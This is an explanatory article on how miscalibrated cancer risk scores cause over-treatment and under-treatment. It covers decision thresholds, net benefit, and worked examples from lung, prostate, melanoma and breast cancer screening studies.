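# Over-treatment and under-treatment from miscalibrated risk scores in cancer screening and dermatology

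## Risk scores, decision thresholds and the harms of error

A cancer risk score is a formula or trained computer program that estimates the probability that a person has cancer or will develop it within a stated time. It uses inputs such as age, family history, blood tests, genetic variants and features of a scan to produce a predicted risk, such as 12%. Doctors use predicted risks to decide who needs more testing and who can safely have less. They take an action, such as a biopsy (taking a tissue sample to examine under a microscope), when the predicted risk is at or above a level called the decision threshold. If the predicted risks are too high, people undergo procedures they did not need, and if they are too low, doctors miss cancers or find them late.

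### From a predicted risk to an action

A chest scan of a 62-year-old former smoker might, for example, show a 9-millimetre nodule, a small round spot on the lung. Most nodules are benign, but a few are early cancers. The British Thoracic Society's *BTS Guidelines for the investigation and management of pulmonary nodules* (2015) come with risk calculators for this situation. The doctor first enters the patient's details and the nodule's size and shape into the Brock model. If the predicted risk is below 10%, the patient has another CT scan after three months to see whether the nodule has grown. If it is above 10%, the patient normally has a PET-CT scan, which shows how much of a sugar-like tracer the nodule takes up, and the doctor recalculates the risk with a second formula, the Herder model. If the new risk is below 10%, the patient still has repeat scans. Between 10% and 70%, the doctor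 considers a biopsy, and above 70%, surgery to remove the nodule is the favoured option.

Suppose the Brock model predicts a 14% risk of cancer for a patient, when only 6 in 100 patients like her have it. She has a PET-CT scan and quite possibly a needle biopsy, which can collapse the lung. An accurate prediction would have led to one more CT scan instead. If the model predicts 6% when the true risk is 14%, she waits three months despite needing investigation now. Many errors don't change a patient's care. At the second step, for example, a patient with a predicted risk of 30% and a true risk of 50% is a candidate for biopsy at either figure.

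In breast screening, the risk score determines a woman's screening schedule. *Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening* (Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues, 2025) reports on WISDOM, a large American trial that combined a questionnaire-based model with gene sequencing and a polygenic score (a sum of many small genetic effects). Women with a five-year risk of 6% or more, or with a high-risk gene variant, were to have a mammogram or an MRI scan every six months, alternating between the two. Those in the top 2.5% of risk for their age were to have a mammogram every year, and women at average risk one every two years. Women in their forties with a five-year risk under 1.3% were to have no mammograms until their risk reached that figure or they turned 50.

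Prostate cancer risk calculators are used to decide whether a man should have a biopsy. In *External Validation of MRI-Based Prostate Cancer Risk Calculators*, Grießner, Luck and colleagues (2026) tested two that use MRI findings to estimate the probability of clinically significant cancer, defined as ISUP grade group 2 or higher on a five-step scale of how aggressive the tissue looks. A man whose risk is low enough can put off the biopsy.

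Melanoma, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers, involves two separate decisions. Before diagnosis, a doctor decides whether to cut out a suspicious mole, and image classifiers (programs trained on photographs of skin) can estimate the probability that it is malignant. After diagnosis, the decision is whether to perform a sentinel lymph node biopsy, which removes the first lymph node that drains the melanoma to see whether the cancer has spread. Guidelines recommend the biopsy when the predicted risk of a positive node exceeds 10% and suggest considering it between 5% and 10%, according to *Gene Expression Profile-Based Test to Predict Melanoma Sentinel Node Status* (2025). Alberta Health Services advises doctors to consider using a calculator to estimate this risk, preferably the one from the Melanoma Institute Australia.

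### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is how well a score ranks people with the outcome above people without it. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, so that of 100 people with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 have the outcome. The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every predicted risk leaves it unchanged, but a score that was well calibrated would then predict only half the observed risk.

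Researchers describe calibration errors with a few standard numbers. The E/O ratio divides expected cases by observed cases, so a score that predicts 30 cancers in a group where 20 occur has an E/O of 1.5. Calibration-in-the-large gives the average error on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the outcome and the probability of its absence), and here a negative value means overestimation. The calibration slope describes the spread of the predictions. Its ideal value is 1, and a slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low predictions too low. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model for coronary artery disease that had a calibration-in-the-large of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 in Austrian patients. On average, its predicted odds were nearly three times too high, enough to make a real risk of 26% look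 like 50%, and its predictions were also too extreme. A score can have an E/O of exactly 1 and still be miscalibrated, because overestimates for some people can cancel underestimates for others.

Researchers find such errors through external validation, which tests a finished score on people whose data were not used to build it. Recalibration then adjusts the score's outputs to match the outcome frequencies observed in a given population. Even good calibration describes accuracy across groups of patients. Van Calster and colleagues call predictions that are correct for every possible combination of patient characteristics a "utopic goal".

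Two risk scores can have similar discrimination but different calibration. The same paper illustrates this with two scores for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. QRISK2 comes from British general-practice records, and NICE Framingham is an older American equation modified by NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England. The paper reports almost identical AUCs, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. Yet at the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 selects 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while NICE Framingham selects 206.

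One of those figures is a slip. The data come from Collins and Altman (2012), in *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom*, who tested both scores on the records of two million patients, and in their results 0.776 is Framingham's AUC for women. For men it was 0.750. So Framingham was also a little worse at ranking men, and some of the surplus might be due to that instead of to calibration. Fortunately Collins and Altman also counted, per 1,000 men, how many cardiovascular events fell above and below various thresholds:

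| Score and threshold | Men at or above threshold | Events among them | Events among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRISK2 at 20% | 110 | 18 | 36 |
| NICE Framingham at 20% | 206 | 27 | 27 |
| QRISK2 at 15% | 191 | 27 | 27 |

The events were recorded over a median follow-up of under six years, so they understate the ten-year risk. Lowering QRISK2's threshold to 15% makes the two scores nearly equivalent. QRISK2 then selects 191 men and Framingham 206, and each group includes 27 events. Of the 96 extra men Framingham selected before this change, roughly 81 were therefore due to calibration, since the equation overestimated men's risk by about five percentage points, and only about 15 to weaker ranking.

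It is less clear whether doctors would have over-treated those men, because Framingham's larger group did include nine more events. *Predicting cardiovascular risk in England and Wales* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues, 2008), from the team that built QRISK2, provides better evidence. Of 112,156 people at high risk according to Framingham, 41% were at low risk according to QRISK2. The observed ten-year risk among this 41% was 16.6%, below the 20% threshold for treatment. Although Framingham's estimates were too high on average, they were too low for another group of 11,962 people, who were below the threshold on Framingham but above it on QRISK2, and whose observed risk was 23.3%. Developers' comparisons tend to favour their own score, but Collins and Altman, who were independent, also preferred QRISK2. These comparisons all assume the 20% threshold, which Collins and Altman thought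 might need revisiting. With a lower threshold, many of the same people would count as correctly treated.

*Comparison of Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Based Risk Calculators to Predict Prostate Cancer Risk* tested four calculators on 2,181 patients from three cohorts. All four had good discrimination but tended to underestimate risk in one of the cohorts.

### Four harms that are easy to confuse

A false positive occurs when a score or test flags someone who does not have the cancer. The harm is anxiety and further testing, sometimes including a biopsy. The National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Screening Overview (PDQ®)* gives a false-positive rate of 5% to 10% per screen for both mammography and the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, and a person's chance of having had a false positive grows with repeated screens. In one analysis the institute cites, screening 10,000 women every year for ten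 years from the age of 60 prevents 43 deaths from breast cancer and produces nearly 5,000 false positives, which lead to nearly 1,000 unnecessary biopsies.

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. It is hard to recognize because the biopsy result is correct. Once a patient is treated, nobody can know what the cancer would have done without treatment, so researchers can only estimate overdiagnosis across populations.

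Good calibration does not prevent overdiagnosis, and can even conceal it, because most scores predict whether doctors will find a cancer, not whether the cancer will harm the patient. The National Cancer Institute gives a hypothetical example in which blue-eyed men are more eager than other men to have PSA tests and biopsies. Doctors would then find more prostate cancer in blue-eyed men, although eye colour has nothing to do with the disease. A score built on records of these diagnoses would assign blue-eyed men a higher risk, and it would appear well calibrated in a validation study that used similar records.

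Over-treatment covers any test, procedure or treatment that a correct risk estimate would not have justified, and the treatment of an overdiagnosed cancer. Some authors use the word more narrowly. *Benefits and harms of prostate cancer screening*, a modelling study, counts overdiagnosed men as over-treated only if they go on to surgery or radiotherapy, which excludes needless biopsies. Overdiagnosis usually leads to over-treatment because, as *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* explains, doctors cannot tell a harmless early cancer from a dangerous one at diagnosis and so manage them all alike. However, many men with low-risk prostate cancer choose active surveillance, in which they have regular checks and are treated only if needed, although the repeat tests and worry are also a burden.

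Under-treatment, the reverse error, occurs when a patient does not get, or gets late, tests or treatment that a correct risk estimate would have justified. A clean result can make this worse by falsely reassuring the patient. One common proxy for under-treatment is the interval cancer, a cancer diagnosed between a negative screen and the next planned one. The proxy is imperfect because some interval cancers grow so fast that no reasonable screening schedule would have caught them, even with a perfect risk score.

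These harms can also follow one another in a single patient. Suppose a man has a biopsy because his predicted risk was inflated. The biopsy finds a real cancer, so he is not a false positive, but the cancer is slow-growing and would never have troubled him, and the surgery to treat it leaves him incontinent.

### Three sources of an unnecessary biopsy

A large number of negative biopsies does not by itself show that a score overestimates risk. Esserman and colleagues note that 75% of the breast biopsies that follow screening in the United States are benign, but we cannot judge calibration from that figure alone.

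Suppose that 100 men are candidates for a prostate biopsy, that 12 of them have clinically significant cancer, and that the clinic biopsies men whose estimated risk is at least 10%. A perfectly calibrated score puts 60 men at 5%, of whom 3 have significant cancer, and 40 men at 22.5%, of whom 9 do. The clinic biopsies those 40 men, finds no significant cancer in 31 of them, and misses the 3 cancers among the other 60.

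There are at least three ways for the same clinic to end up with 100 biopsies, 88 of them negative:

- The score is miscalibrated. It doubles every risk, so the two groups get 10% and 45% and everyone reaches the threshold. The ranking, and therefore the AUC, is as good as before.
- The score has no discrimination. It gives all 100 men the average risk of 12%. This is perfectly calibrated and useless.
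- The clinic sets its threshold at 5% on purpose, because it would rather do 60 more biopsies than miss 3 cancers. Nothing is wrong with the score.

These problems need different remedies. Recalibration would correct the doubled risks, but it would not help a score that cannot tell the men apart, which needs better predictors. Setting a low threshold involves a judgement about how many needless biopsies are acceptable to find one cancer. Net benefit makes that judgement explicit by subtracting a weighted share of false positives from the share of true positives.

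Guidelines deliberately set a low threshold for sentinel lymph node biopsy. At a threshold of 10%, they accept that a patient whose risk is just high enough to qualify has a 90% chance of an operation that finds no spread. In *Gene Expression Profile-Based Test to Predict Melanoma Sentinel Node Status*, 1,761 patients had the operation and 310 had a positive node, so 82% of the operations found no spread. One would have to compare each patient's predicted risk with the results to learn whether those risks had been overestimated.

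### What each kind of study can reveal

Validation studies make that comparison, but they usually stop at the diagnosis and do not follow what happened to the patients. They also often omit calibration: Van Calster and colleagues cite several systematic reviews in which researchers had assessed it far less often than discrimination. Researchers can use theory and simulation to estimate how many needless biopsies or missed cancers to expect from a calibration error, though the National Cancer Institute warns that such models are only as good as their assumptions, particularly about how a cancer develops if left alone. Randomised trials give the strongest evidence on whether care guided by a score helps or harms people, but they test the score, the threshold and the follow-up together, so researchers cannot tell from a disappointing result which part failed. Studies of routine use record what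 doctors and patients do with a score, but their results are harder to interpret because people who attend screening tend to be healthier anyway. Studies of the harms themselves count complications, anxiety and late diagnoses, mostly without recording the predicted risk that led to them. Moynihan, Henry and Moons (2014) point out in *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* that standard evaluations of diagnostic tests usually measure how well a test detects a disease, not how well it detects disease that matters. Few studies follow every step from a calibration error to a changed decision to a harmed patient, so most of the case has to come from combining evidence on the separate steps.

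## How a wrong probability becomes a wrong decision

A calibration error changes a patient's care only when it puts the predicted risk on the wrong side of the decision threshold. How much harm this does depends on the reasons for choosing that threshold.

### Where a threshold comes from

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to biopsy a patient whose risk of cancer is p. If the patient has cancer, the biopsy brings a benefit B compared with doing nothing. If not, it does a harm H. The average gain from a biopsy is then pB − (1 − p)H, which is negative at low risks and positive at high ones. The rational threshold t is the risk at which the gain is zero:

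tB = (1 − t)H, and therefore B/H = (1 − t)/t

Acting when risk reaches a threshold t implies that one true positive is worth (1 − t)/t false positives. That is nineteen at a threshold of 5%, nine at 10% and four at 20%. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk were 20% or more. His threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, express the same threshold as no more than five biopsies to find one cancer.

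The calculation also works in the other direction, from harms to a threshold. In one table of *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) assign a harm of 95 to an undetected disease, 15 to a disease that doctors detect and treat, 5 to an unneeded intervention and 0 to leaving a healthy person alone. Intervening therefore reduces harm by 80 if the person has the disease and adds 5 if not, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

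B is easy to get wrong because it is an average over all the cancers that biopsies find, including overdiagnosed ones, and finding those doesn't help the patient. If half of the cancers in the example above were overdiagnosed, the average benefit would fall from 80 to 40 and the threshold would rise to 11%, before counting the harm of treating them. A clinic that sets its threshold as though none were overdiagnosed will do too many biopsies, even with a perfectly calibrated score.

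B and H also depend on what happens to patients below the threshold. The British Thoracic Society's guideline favours surgery for a lung nodule when the predicted risk of cancer is above 70%. This threshold implies that an unnecessary operation does more than twice as much harm as going straight to surgery does good when the nodule is cancer. Such a high threshold is justified because that benefit is small. A patient just under 70% is a candidate for a biopsy, which will probably reveal any cancer, so going straight to surgery gains only a little time.

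### Net benefit

Net benefit uses this exchange rate to grade a score. In a group of n people, of whom the score correctly flags TP and wrongly flags FP,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

"Treating" here means taking the action that the threshold is used to decide on, such as a biopsy. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero, because it produces neither true nor false positives. If π is the event rate (the share of the group who have the outcome) and t is the threshold, treating everyone has a net benefit of π − (1 − π) × t/(1 − t), which simplifies to (π − t)/(1 − t). This is positive when the threshold is below the event rate and negative when it is above.

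Patients and doctors differ in the thresholds they would accept, so researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds in a graph called a decision curve. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if the threshold does not reflect the real harms and benefits of the action. The paper also notes that where a clinic already uses a score, the useful comparison is with that score rather than with treating everyone or no one.

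### One thousand people

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 biopsy candidates, 600 have a true cancer risk of 2%, 300 have a risk of 8% and 100 have a risk of 40%, so 12 + 24 + 40 = 76 of them have cancer. The table compares a correct score with several faulty ones when the clinic biopsies everyone whose score is at or above the threshold.

| Threshold | Predicted risk in the 2%, 8% and 40% groups | Biopsies | Cancers found | Net benefit |
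|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2%, 8%, 40% (correct) | 100 | 40 | 0.033 |
| 10% | 2%, 16%, 40% | 400 | 64 | 0.027 |
| 10% | 12%, 16%, 40% | 1,000 | 76 | −0.027 |
| 5% | 2%, 8%, 40% (correct) | 400 | 64 | 0.046 |
| 5% | 12%, 16%, 40% | 1,000 | 76 | 0.027 |
| 5% | 0.2%, 0.8%, 4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All of these scores except the last put the clinic's decisions at odds with nothing but calibration: their AUC is the same, about 0.81.

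At a threshold of 10%, the correct score leads to 40 true positives and 60 false positives per 1,000 people, for a net benefit of 0.040 − 0.060/9 = 0.033. This is equivalent to finding 33 cancers per 1,000 people with no unnecessary biopsies.

If the score gives 16% to the people whose true risk is 8%, the clinic does 300 more biopsies, of which 24 find cancer and 276 do not. If finding one cancer is worth nine needless biopsies, finding 24 is worth 216, so the clinic is worse off by the equivalent of 60 needless biopsies.

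The error counts as a loss even though 24 more people learned that they had cancer, and most of them are probably better off. Nobody could have told them apart from the other 276 in advance, so the error led to 11.5 needless biopsies per cancer found, when the clinic had set its limit at nine. A clinic willing to accept 11.5 would set its threshold at 8%, where the correct score flags exactly the same 400 people.

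If the score also gives 12% to the people whose true risk is 2%, the clinic biopsies everyone. It finds all 76 cancers, but the net benefit is −0.027, so biopsying nobody would have been better by the clinic's own standards.

A clinic with a threshold of 5% cares more about missed cancers than one with a higher threshold, so biopsying everyone becomes a more reasonable policy. Its net benefit is 0.027, compared with 0.046 for the correct score. The worst score here divides every risk by ten. Even people with a true risk of 40% get a score of 4%, so nobody reaches the threshold and the clinic misses all 76 cancers. The clinic would do better to biopsy everyone than to use this score.

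### When a score is worse than no score

Hoessly shows that two simple comparisons settle whether a score does better than these blanket policies:

- It does better than treating no one exactly when the event rate among the people it flags is above t.
- It does better than treating everyone exactly when the event rate among the people it does not flag is below t.

Both come from rearranging the formula for net benefit. If s is the share of people flagged and Y is the event rate among them, net benefit equals s/(1 − t) × (Y − t), which is positive only when Y exceeds t. In the example, 7.6% of people have cancer. The score that flags everyone at a 10% threshold fails because that rate is below the threshold, and the score that flags no one at a 5% threshold fails because the rate is above it.

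These comparisons are practical because they need only a count of cancers on each side of the threshold, but in a small study either one can come out wrong by chance. They are also easy to pass. The score that gives 16% to the 8% group passes both, since cancer is present in 16% of the people it flags and 2% of the rest, but it causes 300 extra biopsies. A decision curve can therefore stay above both blanket policies even when the score causes a lot of over-treatment.

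In an earlier version of the paper, *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026), Hoessly splits net benefit into the net benefit that the predictions would imply if they were correct and a correction for their error. For the score that flags everyone at 10%, the average predicted risk is 16%, so a clinic that trusted it would expect a net benefit of 0.067. The correction is −0.093, so the actual net benefit is −0.027. The clinic would therefore think it was doing better than it could even with a perfectly correct score.

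A calibrated score is, on average, at least as good as either blanket policy, but Hoessly points out that this holds only for the group as a whole. Suppose the 300 people with a predicted risk of 8% are actually 150 people at 2% and 150 at 14%, and the score cannot distinguish them. Its prediction is well calibrated, because 24 of the 300 have cancer. But at a threshold of 10% it flags none of them, so the 150 people with a 14% risk miss a biopsy they should have had. If those 150 share something the score leaves out, such as a family history, using the score under-treats a recognizable group of patients even though it is well calibrated.

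### Which errors do harm at which thresholds

Van Calster and Vickers used simulations to test when miscalibration makes a score worse than a blanket policy. They generated samples of 500,000 patients with event rates of 1%, 20% or 70%, and gave each patient one predictor, whose strength they varied to produce AUCs between 0.57 and 0.998. They knew every patient's true risk because they had generated the data, and they distorted these risks without changing their order. They varied the calibration-in-the-large from −2 to 2 to make the score overestimate or underestimate risk overall, and the calibration slope from 0.25 to 2 to make its predictions too extreme or too moderate.

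Miscalibration always lowered net benefit. Whether it also made the score harmful, meaning worse than treating everyone or treating no one, depended on the threshold:

| Type of error | Where it could do harm |
|---|---|
| Overestimation | Thresholds above the event rate |
| Underestimation | Thresholds below the event rate |
| Too extreme (slope below 1) | Both |
| Too timid (slope above 1) | Nowhere |

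Hoessly's conditions explain the pattern. If a score overestimates everyone's risk, anyone it puts below the threshold really is below it, so using the score cannot be worse than treating everyone. It can be worse than treating no one, because it can flag too many people. But if the score ranks people reasonably well, those it flags have at least the average risk, so their event rate can fall below the threshold only when the threshold is above the overall event rate. The same argument in reverse covers underestimation. Neither failure can happen at thresholds near the event rate, which also explains why net benefit was less sensitive to miscalibration there.

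Whether overestimating or underestimating risk is more dangerous depends on the clinic. Among the melanoma patients in *Gene Expression Profile-Based Test to Predict Melanoma Sentinel Node Status*, the event rate was 18%, well above the 10% threshold for the operation. A calculator that underestimated risk in such patients could do worse than operating on all of them, whereas one that overestimated it could at worst return practice to operating on all of them. In the WISDOM trial, the 6% threshold for six-monthly imaging was far above the average woman's risk, so a score that overestimated risk could do worse than offering the extra scans to no one.

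Better discrimination reduced the effect in the simulations, probably because such a score leaves fewer people near the threshold. A better test might sort the same 1,000 people into 900 with a true risk of 1% and 100 with a true risk of 67%, for an AUC of 0.92. With a biopsy threshold of 10%, the score could then give the 900 a risk of 9%, nine times too high, without changing any decision. But if it gave them 11%, the clinic would biopsy all 900.

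The same pattern appears in real data. Van Calster and Vickers built a model on 150 men at a Norwegian hospital who had had chemotherapy for testicular cancer, and tested it on 315 men in Indiana. Surgeons often remove lymph nodes from the back of the abdomen after this treatment in case they still contain tumour. The model estimated the probability that the tissue was benign, which would make the operation pointless. In Indiana the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.77 and the calibration slope was 0.53, so the predictions were far too extreme. The model was harmful at both low and high thresholds. At thresholds up to 15% it did worse than classifying every patient as positive, and between 65% and 90% it did worse than classifying every patient as negative. Recalibration removed both problems, although Van Calster and Vickers seem to have recalibrated and tested the model on the same patients, which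 would make recalibration look more effective than it was.

They also found the pattern in published validation studies, including one of prostate cancer calculators. In another, by Collins and Altman, NICE Framingham overestimated risk, which made using it harmful at thresholds of around 20% and higher.

### Errors that change no decision

Suppose that a score gives the 1,000 people 2%, 8% and 80%, so that its only error is to double the highest risk. At a threshold of 10%, the clinic biopsies the same 100 people as before and the net benefit is still 0.033. Yet this score expects 116 cancers where there are 76, an E/O ratio of 1.53. The score that caused 300 extra biopsies has an E/O ratio of only 1.32. A validation study that reported nothing but E/O ratios would therefore rank them the wrong way round. What matters for decisions is how many people the error carries across the threshold.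 (In the simulations even small distortions lowered net benefit because the risks varied continuously, so there was nearly always somebody close enough to cross.)

Rapsomaniki, White and colleagues (2011), in *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*, relied on this reasoning when they studied the prediction of cardiovascular disease in 171,175 people. Calibration was reasonably good up to the 20% threshold for prescribing statins and less good above it, but they expected the errors above the threshold to matter little, because people in that range would get statins anyway. They also compared a crude model, based mainly on age, sex and region, with one that added smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. The fuller model helped people whose risk was between about 5% and 25% under the crude model. It made almost no difference for everybody else, because their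 risk was too far from 20% for a new estimate to change their treatment.

An error of this kind still misinforms the patient. A woman who is told she has an 80% chance of cancer, when her actual chance is 40%, will have the same biopsy but will worry much more in the two weeks before it. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) note in *Tipping the Balance* that overestimates can cause needless alarm and lead to unwarranted treatment, while underestimates can give false hope.

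The same wrong estimate may also affect a second decision with a different threshold. In the lung nodule guideline, for example, a 40% risk favors biopsy and an 80% risk favors surgery. Patients' thresholds also differ. Van Calster and Vickers point out that an estimate that is too low is more dangerous for someone who wants to be very sure before forgoing tests, while one that is too high is more dangerous for someone who would accept an intervention only at a high risk. An error can therefore leave a clinic's usual decision unchanged but still mislead a patient whose threshold is different.

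### Whether overestimation is the safe error

Missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a harmless mole, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this argument to defend a risk score that errs on the high side. In *Multimodal classification of skin lesions based on lightweight gated low-rank hyper-fusion network*, they present GLHF-Net, a neural network that estimates the probability that a skin lesion is malignant from a magnified photograph, the patient's age and sex, and the lesion's location on the body. Its AUC was 0.92. Its expected calibration error was 0.15, meaning that predicted and observed frequencies differed by 15 percentage points on average. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the network overestimates malignancy, but call this "an intentional and clinically favorable trade-off" because it protects sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions that the network flags.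 Sensitivity was 89%, and 97% of the lesions that the network cleared were benign.

It is reasonable to prefer needless biopsies to missed cancers, but the threshold should reflect that preference. A clinic that biopsies at 5% has already decided that finding one cancer is worth nineteen needless biopsies. If the score also inflates the risks, the clinic applies the same preference twice. In the 1,000-person example, inflation at the 5% threshold leads the clinic to biopsy everyone, and the net benefit drops from 0.046 to 0.027. This is one of the settings in which overestimation can't do worse than a blanket policy, but the loss is still equivalent to 360 needless biopsies.

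It is also doubtful that the overestimation improved GLHF-Net's sensitivity. Wang and colleagues chose the network's threshold, 0.402, after training, by finding the value that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity (the share of benign lesions that the network clears) in a separate set of patients. This method, known as the Youden index, depends only on how the network ranks the lesions. If the outputs were recalibrated so that 0.402 became 0.2, the method would give a threshold of 0.2 and the network would flag the same lesions. The training protocol may have improved the ranking, but that would be a gain in discrimination. Wang and colleagues' comparisons varied the network's structure and kept the training protocol the same, so they did not test this.

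Choosing a cut-off by the Youden index also implies a preference about how many needless biopsies to accept for each cancer found. Maximizing the index is equivalent to maximizing net benefit at a risk threshold equal to the event rate, which here is the share of lesions that are malignant. The published results imply that this share was about 20% in the test set, so the 0.402 cut-off implies accepting about four needless biopsies to find one cancer. A doctor who biopsies at a true risk of 10% would accept nine, which is more than twice as cautious. Nobody seems to have chosen the figure of four, which follows from the mix of lesions in HAM10000, the public image collection that Wang and colleagues used.

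The distortion also looks more like a side effect of training that Wang and colleagues justified afterwards than an intentional choice. They attribute it partly to focal loss, a training formula that gives less weight to cases the network already classifies well. They say it heavily penalizes errors on malignant lesions, but the formula they print gives malignant lesions a weight of 0.25 and benign ones 0.75. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that training with focal loss does not in general produce true probabilities, and that its estimates can be too high or too low. With Wang and colleagues' settings, a network that minimized the loss perfectly would give about 18% to a lesion with a true risk of 5%, and about 44% to a lesion with a true risk of 60%. Real networks don't minimize the loss perfectly, and GLHF-Net's outputs evidently ran high overall.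 Still, someone worried about melanoma would not choose a formula that tends to understate the risk of the most suspicious lesions.

*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tests more directly whether inflated probabilities increase sensitivity, using data from 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, about 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. Developers often worry that a model will miss the rarer outcome, so they balance the training data, for example by discarding benign cases until half of the remaining cases are malignant. This multiplies the odds of malignancy in the data by about four, and the model learns the inflated odds. Models trained on balanced data had a calibration-in-the-large between −1.32 and −1.50, meaning their predicted odds were roughly four times too high. Models trained on the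 original data were well calibrated.

The balanced models ranked patients no better than the ordinary models, and every AUC was 0.79 or 0.80. At the usual threshold of 50%, the balanced models flagged far more of the malignant tumours than the ordinary models, which had a sensitivity of about 30%. But when van den Goorbergh and colleagues lowered the threshold for the ordinary models to 19%, they got about the same sensitivity and specificity as with balancing. The decision was whether to refer a woman for specialist cancer surgery. At thresholds of 30% or more, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, so referring no one would have been better than following them. This matches the harm that the theory predicts when a model overestimates risk and the threshold is above the event rate.

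That study covered only logistic regression, a fairly simple model. Andersen and colleagues tested balancing with several kinds of machine learning on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, and again it did not improve discrimination and generally worsened calibration. None of their datasets concerned cancer, and balancing differs from focal loss, so this evidence applies only indirectly to GLHF-Net. For cancer, *Segmentation-Guided Hybrid Deep Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Detection and Risk Prediction* reports that a lung nodule classifier had a higher net benefit with calibrated outputs than with uncalibrated ones, most clearly at thresholds between 10% and 40%.

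Overestimating risk can help when the treatment threshold is too high. Rapsomaniki and colleagues imagine an effective treatment that costs almost nothing, so everyone should have it, but a guideline reserves it for people at high risk. A score that consistently overestimates risk would then do more good than an accurate one, because more people would get the treatment. They regard this apparent superiority as misleading, since the fault lies with the threshold and the benefit lasts only until somebody corrects it. Overestimation might also help in a clinic whose software has a fixed cut-off that is too high, but if the clinic lowers the cut-off without knowing that the risks are inflated, it will start to over-treat.

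Inflated probabilities also take a choice away from patients. The man in the earlier example would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk were at least 20%. If his true risk is 8% and the score quadruples his odds, as the balanced ovarian models did, he will be told his risk is 26%. He will then agree to a biopsy that he would have refused at his true risk, and neither he nor his doctor will be able to notice the error. With a calibrated score, the doctor could still recommend a biopsy at 8%, but would have to tell him that 11 or 12 men like him have a needless biopsy for every cancer found.

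## Cohort studies of breast cancer risk models

Breast cancer models predict risk over several years, so researchers check their calibration with cohort studies. They record each woman's details when she joins, calculate her predicted risk for the next five or ten years, and later find out from cancer registries who developed the disease. The sum of the predicted risks is the expected number of cases, the E in the E/O ratio. Researchers then sort the women into ten equal groups by predicted risk and compare expected with observed cases in each group. Some women die or leave the study early, so researchers often estimate the observed risk with the Kaplan-Meier method, which counts each woman only for as long as they could follow her.

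A case-control study compares women who have cancer with women who don't. It cannot test calibration in this way because the researchers decide what share of the sample has cancer. *Improving breast cancer risk assessment with neighborhood indicators using a case-control study* therefore presents its calibration results only as relative comparisons.

### The models and their thresholds

Most models start from the rate of breast cancer at each age in some population, and raise or lower it according to a woman's risk factors. If the starting rate is wrong, everyone's predicted risk is wrong in the same direction. Four models are in wide use:

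| Model | Main inputs |
|---|---|
| Gail | Age, age at first period and first birth, close relatives with breast cancer, earlier breast biopsies |
| BCSC (Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium) | Age, race and ethnicity, family history, earlier biopsies, breast density |
| Tyrer-Cuzick, also called IBIS | The Gail inputs, more distant relatives, body mass index, hormone use, breast density |
| BOADICEA | Detailed family history, rare gene variants, a polygenic score, lifestyle and hormonal factors, breast density |

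Breast density is the share of a mammogram taken up by glandular and supporting tissue instead of fat. Dense tissue makes cancer more likely and hides tumours from the radiologist.

Doctors compare the models' results with a few thresholds. A five-year risk of 1.67% is the usual threshold for increased risk. According to RSNA's *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores Over Time*, the 2026 guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres, round this to 1.7% and advise women above it to consider MRI scans as well as yearly mammograms from the age of 35. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends risk-reducing medication at a five-year risk of 3%. American Cancer Society guidelines use lifetime risk instead, and make a woman eligible for MRI at 20%.

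### What an E/O ratio of 1.25 does

Brantley, Ahearn and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of general-population breast cancer risk prediction models in an international consortium*, tested five established models on 1,595,977 women from 21 cohorts in North America, Europe and Australia, using only the classical risk factors that women report in questionnaires. Within five years, 19,062 of the women developed invasive breast cancer. The models were almost equally poor at ranking women of the same age, with pooled AUCs of 0.57 to 0.58, but their pooled ratios of expected to observed cases (E/O) ranged from 0.83 to 1.25. For 19,062 cancers, those ratios would correspond to roughly 15,800 expected cases for one model and 23,800 for another.

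If a model with an E/O of 1.25 overestimates everyone's risk in the same proportion, a woman with a predicted risk of 1.67% has a true risk of 1.34%. The model therefore wrongly places women with true risks between 1.34% and 1.67% above the 1.67% threshold. *Incorporating Continuous Mammographic Density Into the BOADICEA Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Model* (Ficorella, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) reports calculated five-year risks for 20,092 Swedish women who attended screening. In one version, based on age and density, 40% of the women had risks between 1% and 1.67%, and 25% had higher risks. If the 40% are spread evenly across their band, inflating every risk by a quarter would move half of them above the threshold, and the share of women flagged would rise from 25% to about 45%.

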